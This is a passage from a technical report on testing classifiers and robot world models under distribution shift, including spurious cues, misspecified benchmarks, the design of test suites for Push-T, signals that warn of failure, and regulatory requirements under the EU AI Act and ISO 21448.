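The line rises if $q$ is above 0.8 and falls if it is below. The ranking of the predictors changes once the cue becomes less reliable than the material, even if the cue doesn't reverse.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) obtained the same result with simulated data in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They trained with $s = 1$ on the outcome $y = ax + s\,b\cdot r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ holds the non-causal ones. A predictor that used all the features beat one that used only $x$ when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test, but lost to it when $s$ became −1. Relying on a background cue therefore helps wherever the cue holds, which is why ordinary training encourages it.

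Real classifiers also depend on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, on pictures of the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time against water and 70.1% against land. It recognised landbirds 99.1% of the time against land and 90.5% against water.

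Using the same birds matters because different photographs can differ in more than their backgrounds. The CounterAnimals benchmark compares different photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap between the two groups remained after the backgrounds were removed, so the background alone can't explain the original gap. The animals in the photographs with uncommon surroundings may be harder to recognise. Conversely, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that high accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on the object. On Push-T, an evaluator can avoid both problems by changing only the suspected cue in each episode.

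### Benchmarks in which the cue never fails

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, ask whether popular shifted benchmarks can detect this kind of shortcut, and derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on an unreliable cue. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states a version of the condition in words. The shift has to reverse the correlation between the cue and the answer, or make the cue sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the block example, this corresponds to $q$ falling below 0.8.

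When the conditions hold, the strong positive line disappears. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore call a benchmark misspecified if it still shows the line, and they found that most of the leading datasets they examined do.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could pass a test at a second hospital if that hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, but it would still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

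A test split can be misspecified for one purpose and still be useful for another. ImageNetV2 is a poor test of whether a classifier relies on unreliable cues, but it's a good test of how much accuracy the classifier loses on new photographs.

A benchmark without the line is not necessarily well specified, although Stanford HAI's article describes such benchmarks that way. The line can disappear for other reasons. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative. The relation was also weak under random noise in Miller and colleagues' data. A strong line is therefore a good reason to doubt that a benchmark tests shortcuts, but if there is no line, the evaluator still has to identify the cue and check that it changes.

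### Failures hidden in the average

A benchmark can contain scenes in which the cue fails and still show a rising line overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such scenes. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted test cases each model got right. The method then searches for a subset $S$ of fixed size that makes the correlation as low as possible:

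$$\min_{S}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}},\ \text{acc}_{S}\big).$$

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation across models, using some models to choose the subset and different ones to measure the final correlation. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test cases | Largest subset with a negative relation | Share |
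|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in photographs and drawings) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. For Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 over the whole test set and −0.77 on 1,000 selected images. Some benchmarks, such as PACS, contain only a small subset where the correlation is negative.

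Searching thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation will find one by chance, so the controls are important. The final correlation comes from models that played no part in selecting the images, so errors peculiar to individual models can't explain it. The negative correlation weakened but remained when the models used for selection and those used for evaluation had different architectures. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, which suggests that general difficulty and wrong labels are not the main cause. The selected X-rays also differed medically, with 68% showing a category of lung-lining conditions, compared with 61% of the full set.

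The size of a subset is harder to interpret than its existence. Take 100 scenes from the new-camera test in the block example.

| Number of scenes | Table only | Material only |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Right | Right |
| 18 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong |

Removing 11 of the 18 scenes in the second row leaves 89. On those, the table predictor is right 79 times and the material predictor 80 times, so the table predictor, which is more accurate on the ordinary test, is now behind. The ranking reverses even though the subset keeps 89% of the test. The table misleads the table predictor in only ten scenes, and the material predictor does better in eight of them.

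MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This result is an average over the selected patients, so those models were not necessarily wrong about most of them, and nearly every model may get many of the selected images right. To measure how much harm a shortcut does, an evaluator should report each model's accuracy on the subset as well as the correlation.

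Vision-language models tested on these datasets without further training gave positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the selected images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the ordinary and shifted images may both be unfamiliar to such models, or may both have been in their training data.

### How far the evidence applies to world models

World models probably have similar problems, because their encoders are also image networks and their training data contain many potential cues, such as the fixed goal marker in the default Push-T recordings.

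The rising line may be less common for world models than for classifiers. In the simplified derivation, models stay on the line because the shift is unrelated to what they have learned. But a planner tends to exploit the errors of the model it uses, so the test conditions depend on the model, as they do under an adversarial shift. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has tested it across a large set of world models.

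The existing comparisons are too small to settle the question. LeWorldModel and PLDM have equal average scores over 13 changes to Push-T but different strengths, which fits the image results without establishing anything general. If an evaluator measured a correlation of zero across $n$ independent models, the usual 95% interval (Fisher's) would be

$$\pm\tanh\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

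If the measured correlation across 10 models is zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.63 to 0.63. The range narrows to ±0.28 with 50 models and ±0.14 with 200. It can't be calculated for three models, the number in the Push-T table, because the formula divides by zero.

Researchers could realistically train 50 compact world models with different seeds, data and settings to test whether models that perform better on new colours also perform better on new sizes or shapes, after accounting for their ordinary success rates. Teney and colleagues' experience shows that the set should also include checkpoints from different stages of training.

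### Adaptation to public benchmarks

Once a shifted benchmark is public, developers can see which design choices raise the score. They may then fit their models to the particular test cases or to the kind of shift the benchmark contains, and these need different checks.

Overfitting to a test set has sometimes proved small. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are ordinary benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tested existing models on newly collected images and found no sign that tuning on the public test set had led to overfitting. The best models even increased their lead. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the test for ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If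 developers had mainly exploited quirks of the old images, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

The evidence for adaptation to a kind of shift is clearer. ImageNet-C is a public benchmark of corrupted photographs, and developers have raised scores on it by training with altered images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) measured how similar the training alterations were to the test corruptions. Models scored better when the two were more similar, and they were significantly less robust to new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Testing on new photographs with the old corruptions would probably not have revealed this weakness.

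Models can also adapt to a shift without anyone intending it. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that large web image datasets already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on those datasets. Recent models' near-maximum scores on such benchmarks could therefore reflect either better generalisation or familiarity with the corruptions. The paper introduces six new types of distortion to separate the two. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about benchmarks of unusual visual styles.

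Fast progress on a benchmark may also result from how the test was built. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. SWAG, a language test, was built with a similar filter. The best model scored 59% at publication, compared with 85% for a human expert, and the language model BERT reached 86% two months later. Taori and colleagues see both cases as evidence that such filters can produce tests that are hard only for a specific class of existing models.

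On Push-T, an evaluator can check for the first form of adaptation by recording new episodes with the same colours and shapes as the public test. Checking for the second requires changes outside the public list. A developer who trains on every colour the platform offers will raise the colour scores, but this may not change how the model handles a change of friction. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends testing image models on several domains instead of one.

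### Refuting a claim and confirming one

A single fixed benchmark is still quite useful because it takes few resources to run and lets people compare models from different groups and years under the same conditions. Results on the rebuilt ImageNet test suggest that such comparisons can stay reliable through years of reuse, at least when the new data resemble the old.

A test on one shift can refute a claim of robustness. If someone claims that a model handles every canvas colour, one colour on which it reliably fails refutes the claim, provided the task is still solvable in that colour. A claim about average performance over many colours takes more evidence to refute, because a model can fail on one colour and still have a good average.

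A pass is worth less, and how much less depends on which faulty models would also have passed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faulty})}.$$

In the block example, suppose a model is equally likely to use only the material or only the table, and the pass mark is 75%. Both kinds of model pass the new-camera test, so a pass leaves the odds at one to one. Only a model that uses the material passes when the lab's habit reverses, so a pass on that test rules out a model that uses only the table. It does not rule out a model that uses a third cue the test left unchanged.

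Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other shifts would remain a concern even if models were robust to every shift in the study.

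## Combining tests into a suite and reporting what it supports

A test suite combines several tests of one model to support a single claim. A good result under one shift is weak evidence of good results under another, so the suite needs a test for every kind of shift the claim covers. The evaluator must divide a limited number of episodes among those tests and any others worth running.

### A plan for 3,000 episodes

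The plan below tests a Push-T planner that uses one saved version of LeWorldModel. It checks whether the planner's success rate falls by no more than 10 percentage points when the canvas is red or blue or when the dot's size changes from 40 to 30 or 50, with one change at a time. The last column shows what to drop first if the budget shrinks.

| Test | Conditions | Episodes per condition | Total | Order of dropping |
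|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original scene, with expert starts and goals | 300 | 300 | Keep |
| Canvas colour | Red and blue, each at half and full strength | 150 | 600 | Half strengths fifth |
| Dot size | 30 and 50 | 200 | 400 | Keep |
| Difficulty check | The same two sizes, with the planner searching in the simulator | 50 | 100 | Keep |
| Action sources | Expert actions, expert actions with detours, random actions, and the sequences with the highest predicted value | 50 | 200 | Keep |
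| Hidden shifts | One setting within the claim and one outside it, both unknown to the developers | 100 | 200 | Keep |
| Red-teaming | Scenes that testers rearrange freely | 100 | 100 | Keep |
| Repeats | Unexpected results, with new random seeds | 100 | 100 | Keep |
| Change during the episode | Block moved 30 pixels at step 10, moved before the start, or not moved | 100 | 300 | Fourth |
| Two shifts together | Full blue canvas and a dot size of 30 | 200 | 200 | Third |
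| Unfamiliar starts | Starts and goals from random trajectories, on a white and a blue canvas | 150 | 300 | Second |
| Attack on the goal image | Random noise and PGD, both with a budget of 4/255 | 100 | 200 | First |

The colour tests reuse 150 of the baseline episodes, which allows a paired comparison. The size tests need newly recorded trajectories, so they use more episodes. If 10% of the colour pairs differ, the 95% interval extends about 5 points on either side of the measured drop, and the interval for the size tests is about as wide. The measured drop must be below about 5 points to show that the true drop is below 10.

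The last four tests are outside the claim, so their results can't change the verdict. Dropping them and the half-strength colours leaves 1,700 episodes. Halving every sample instead would widen the colour intervals to about 7 points either way, and a planner with a true fall of 4 points would then miss the pass mark more than half the time. If outsiders can alter the goal image, the attack belongs in the claim and no longer comes first in the order.

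### Changes before and during an episode

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a benchmark from October 2026, applies 22 static shifts and 20 runtime shifts to simulated tabletop tasks. The evaluator sets static shifts before an episode, while runtime shifts begin during it. For example, a static shift might give the camera a new position, and a runtime shift might move the plate after the robot has picked up the bowl.

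The benchmark tests whole robot policies, so its scores don't isolate the quality of a world model. Three of the 17 policies are world action models, and they appear first in this selection of results.

| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
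| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32.1 points under static shifts and 26.5 points under runtime shifts. The ranking also differed between the two, with MolmoAct2 doing best under static shifts and LingBot-VA under runtime shifts.

Some shifts have both a static version, applied before the task starts, and a runtime version, applied during it. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the receiving object had moved before the start, but only 29.2% when it moved during the task. For camera changes, it did worse on the static version (6.3%) than on the runtime one (60.8%). The two versions of a shift may differ in size or duration, since a static camera shift lasts for the whole episode and a runtime one may be brief. The Push-T plan avoids this problem by moving the block the same distance in both cases.

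Runtime shifts can also show whether a policy uses new information. The researchers briefly froze the camera images just before each change. When the carried object suddenly reappeared on the table, as if the robot had dropped it, π0.5 succeeded 65.3% of the time with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so it was using the new images to recover. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, π0.5 succeeded less often with live images (21.1%) than with frozen ones (41.3%), possibly because seeing the obstacle disrupted the policy more than the obstacle itself did.

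Two other results need checking before anyone relies on them. Pausing the robot after a shift seemed to raise average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five policies tested. But each policy's success rate after a pause is identical under ten shifts, including a camera failure and a reworded instruction. For π0.5 this rate is 93.1%, almost the same as with no shift. The ten figures may all come from one set of runs, or the shifts may have had no effect after the pause.

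The second result is that combining two shifts lowered success far more than either shift alone. When the fit between an object and its container changed and the object also had a new colour, the success rates of all five policies fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%, while each change alone left them at 69.6% or higher. The paper concludes that robustness to single shifts does not reliably carry over to combinations. However, the combined shifts may have made most of the tasks impossible, because the five policies had similar scores and a policy that always solved one of the eight test tasks and failed the other seven would score 12.5%. People reviewed 1,648 scenes, but these appear to contain only single shifts.

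### Whether the model signals that it is outside its range

Success rates don't show whether a model gives any warning before it fails. Dreamer-type models offer a natural warning signal called surprise. At each step, the model predicts the current state $z_t$ from its memory $h_t$, then revises this prediction using the new observation $x_t$. Surprise is the divergence between the two distributions:

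$$\text{surprise} = \text{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big].$$

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes WISER, a method that uses this signal to ignore faulty sensors. If an agent has several sensors, WISER looks for the subset that produces the least surprise. If it has only one, WISER measures how badly the model reconstructs each image without using its memory. If the error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, WISER tries to remove the noise. If the error is still too high, WISER rejects the image, and the agent relies on the model's own predictions until an acceptable image arrives.

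With DreamerV3 on a simulated four-lane road, the single-sensor version scored higher than three alternatives under every type of noise tested. In another test, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 received a video of a robot pouring a drink with 75% of the video corrupted, and WISER raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures appearance and smoothness in a single scene, so it doesn't show that the predicted pouring became more accurate.

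A warning signal can itself fail under an unfamiliar shift. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues compared surprise with a classifier trained to recognise only Gaussian noise. The table gives average driving scores with 75% of the images corrupted.

| Signal used to reject images | Gaussian noise | Colour fringes | Brightness jitter | Glare | Covered areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 571.9 | −188.4 | −466.1 | −578.1 | 483.5 |
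| Surprise | 241.7 | 105.5 | 71.7 | 100.4 | 275.6 |

The scores vary widely between runs, but the classifier clearly did well on the noise it was trained on and badly on jitter. Evaluators should therefore test a warning signal on shifts that its developers did not use to build it.

An agent can sensibly reject surprising images when its camera is broken. But if a block on the table has become heavier, the images are correct and the model's predictions are wrong, so the agent should trust the images.

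Changes in physics can also be hard to detect. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) tested a surprise-based detector on lasting changes to games and simulated robots. The detector, which had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, identified many visual changes almost perfectly, but its AUC was only about 0.51 when the damping of a four-legged robot changed. AUC is the probability that a shifted case gets a higher warning score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

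A short detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that always gives a warning has no delay. On a balancing task, an older detector flagged one change in damping after an average of 1.7 steps, but its AUC for that change was 0.52 and its false-alarm rate on the unchanged task was as high as 68%.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use novelty to change the plan instead of giving a warning. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the encoded images from DINO-WM's training data. Because it reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, they added its error $L_{\text{rec}}$ to the planner's cost:

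$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(\hat z_i),$$

where $\hat z_i$ are the predicted states and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for a pile of particles, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth.

These gains are uncertain because each average covers only five scenes, and the reported figures use the best weight for each task. On the cloth, the distance was 5.4 with a weight of 0.25, 8.2 with 0.375 and 6.1 with 0.5, which looks more like chance than a steady effect. The penalty also discourages useful states that are new. And since the detector checks only predicted states, it can miss wrong predictions that look familiar, such as a cube in the gripper after a missed grasp.

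### Scoring failures with and without a warning

An evaluator can score warnings by recording four outcomes instead of two. In this invented example, both planners succeed in 60 of 100 episodes.

| Outcome | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a warning | 54 | 57 |
| Success with a warning (false alarm) | 6 | 3 |
| Failure with a warning | 30 | 8 |
| Failure without a warning (silent failure) | 10 | 32 |

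Planner A has far fewer silent failures but more false alarms. If every warning stops the robot in time, and a stop does a fraction $\lambda$ of the harm of a silent failure, the total harm is $10 + 36\lambda$ for A and $32 + 11\lambda$ for B. A is therefore better if $\lambda$ is below 0.88.

A warning should count only if it comes early enough to prevent the failure. The evaluator should set its threshold on separate ordinary episodes and report false alarms per episode, because a low rate per step can still affect many episodes. If the steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step produces at least one false alarm in 39% of 50-step episodes.

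LeWorldModel has no built-in warning of failure, but it predicts a state for every fifth time step, so the evaluator can compare these predictions with encodings of the real images as the plan runs. This comparison needs no additional episodes, although it can't warn of a failure before the robot starts to move.

### Private splits and criteria set in advance

A private split is a test set that the evaluator hides from the developers. It should include some undisclosed kinds of shift as well as new scenes, because developers can adapt a model to the kinds they know. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on ten of the benchmark's shifts, using tasks that were not in the test. Average success under those shifts rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two thirds of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success with changed camera positions reached only 20.8%.

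Repeated scoring also weakens a private split. If a developer submits 20 models that each have a true success rate of 80%, and the evaluator runs 200 episodes on each, the highest score will be about 85% by chance. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this effect.

The evaluator should regularly replace part of the split and replace any scenes that have leaked. Sending scenes to a model on a company's server may count as a leak, because the company can store them. Each new version should keep some old scenes, and the evaluator should run a few earlier models on both versions. If those models' scores change, the new split is probably easier or harder than the old one.

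Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the pass mark, the warning threshold and the rules for excluding faulty episodes. Publishing a cryptographic hash of this document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, lets readers check that it hasn't changed. In the Push-T plan, the planner has to pass all six declared conditions. This makes a false pass less likely than with one condition, so the pass mark needs no correction for multiple tests. However, it also makes a good planner more likely to fail.

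### What official frameworks require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article sets no numerical pass mark, but the instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and metrics. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, have protection against adversarial examples. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

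As of December 2026, the requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, AI-enabled machinery now follows its own sector's rules, so Article 15 will not apply directly to many robots. The Commission has to add the relevant requirements to the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028.

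For road vehicles, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, even though nothing has broken. It distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and provides for evaluating the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios of both kinds. Acceptance criteria for this risk are set before the evaluation. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so pixel attacks need a separate assessment. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO began work on a draft revision in July 2026.

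Evaluators can't list unknown scenarios in advance, but they can sample scenes at random from actual use. If they find no new hazard in 1,000 independent scenes, they can be 95% confident that such hazards occur in less than 0.3% of scenes. The estimate holds only while the conditions of use stay the same.

### A one-page report

The template below follows the Push-T plan, with invented results. Each fall in success is in percentage points, with its 95% interval in brackets.

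| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One saved version of the model, with the planner settings from the claim statement |
| Claim | Success falls by no more than 10 points under each of six declared changes |
| Pass mark, set in advance | The upper end of every interval is below 10 points |
| Baseline | 276 successes in 300 episodes (92.0%) |
| Canvas half red | 2.0 (−2.3 to 6.3) |
| Canvas half blue | 2.0 (−1.9 to 5.9) |
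| Canvas fully red | 3.3 (−1.3 to 8.0) |
| Canvas fully blue | 6.7 (1.2 to 12.1) |
| Dot size 30 | 3.0 (−2.3 to 8.3) |
| Dot size 50 | 1.0 (−4.0 to 6.0) |
| Difficulty check | 48 successes in 50 at each dot size, with the planner searching in the simulator |
| Warnings under the six changes | 64 of 109 failures and 53 of 891 successes |
| Results outside the claim | Goal image with random noise: 91 of 100 successes; with PGD: 31 of 100; other tests in an appendix |
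| Tests dropped or episodes excluded | None |

A conclusion that matches this evidence would read:

> On simulated Push-T with expert starts and goals, this model and planner met the 10-point limit under five of the six declared changes. Under the sixth, a fully blue canvas, the measured fall was 6.7 points, but the true fall could be as large as 12.1, so the test did not establish the full claim. Under the six changes, 4.5% of episodes ended in failure without a warning. These results do not cover other colours, block shapes, planners or physical robots.

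The claim "The model is robust to changes in colour and size" would be too strong, because the test covered two colours and two new sizes, and the model missed the pass mark on one of those colours.

### A checklist for judging another team's report

- Does the report name the exact model version, planner and use that the claim covers?
- Do the baseline and the shifted test differ only in the shift?
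- Has anyone shown that the shifted scenes, including combined ones, are still solvable?
- Does the report give the number of episodes and an interval for every score?
- Do any results look too similar, such as identical scores under unrelated shifts?
- Could the developers have trained on the test scenes, or on the same kinds of shift?
- Did the attacks beat random noise, and did they take any defences into account?
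- Does the report count silent failures and false alarms separately?
- Did the team set the pass mark before the first run, and does it list every test it dropped?
- Does the conclusion mention any shift, robot or setting that the team did not test?
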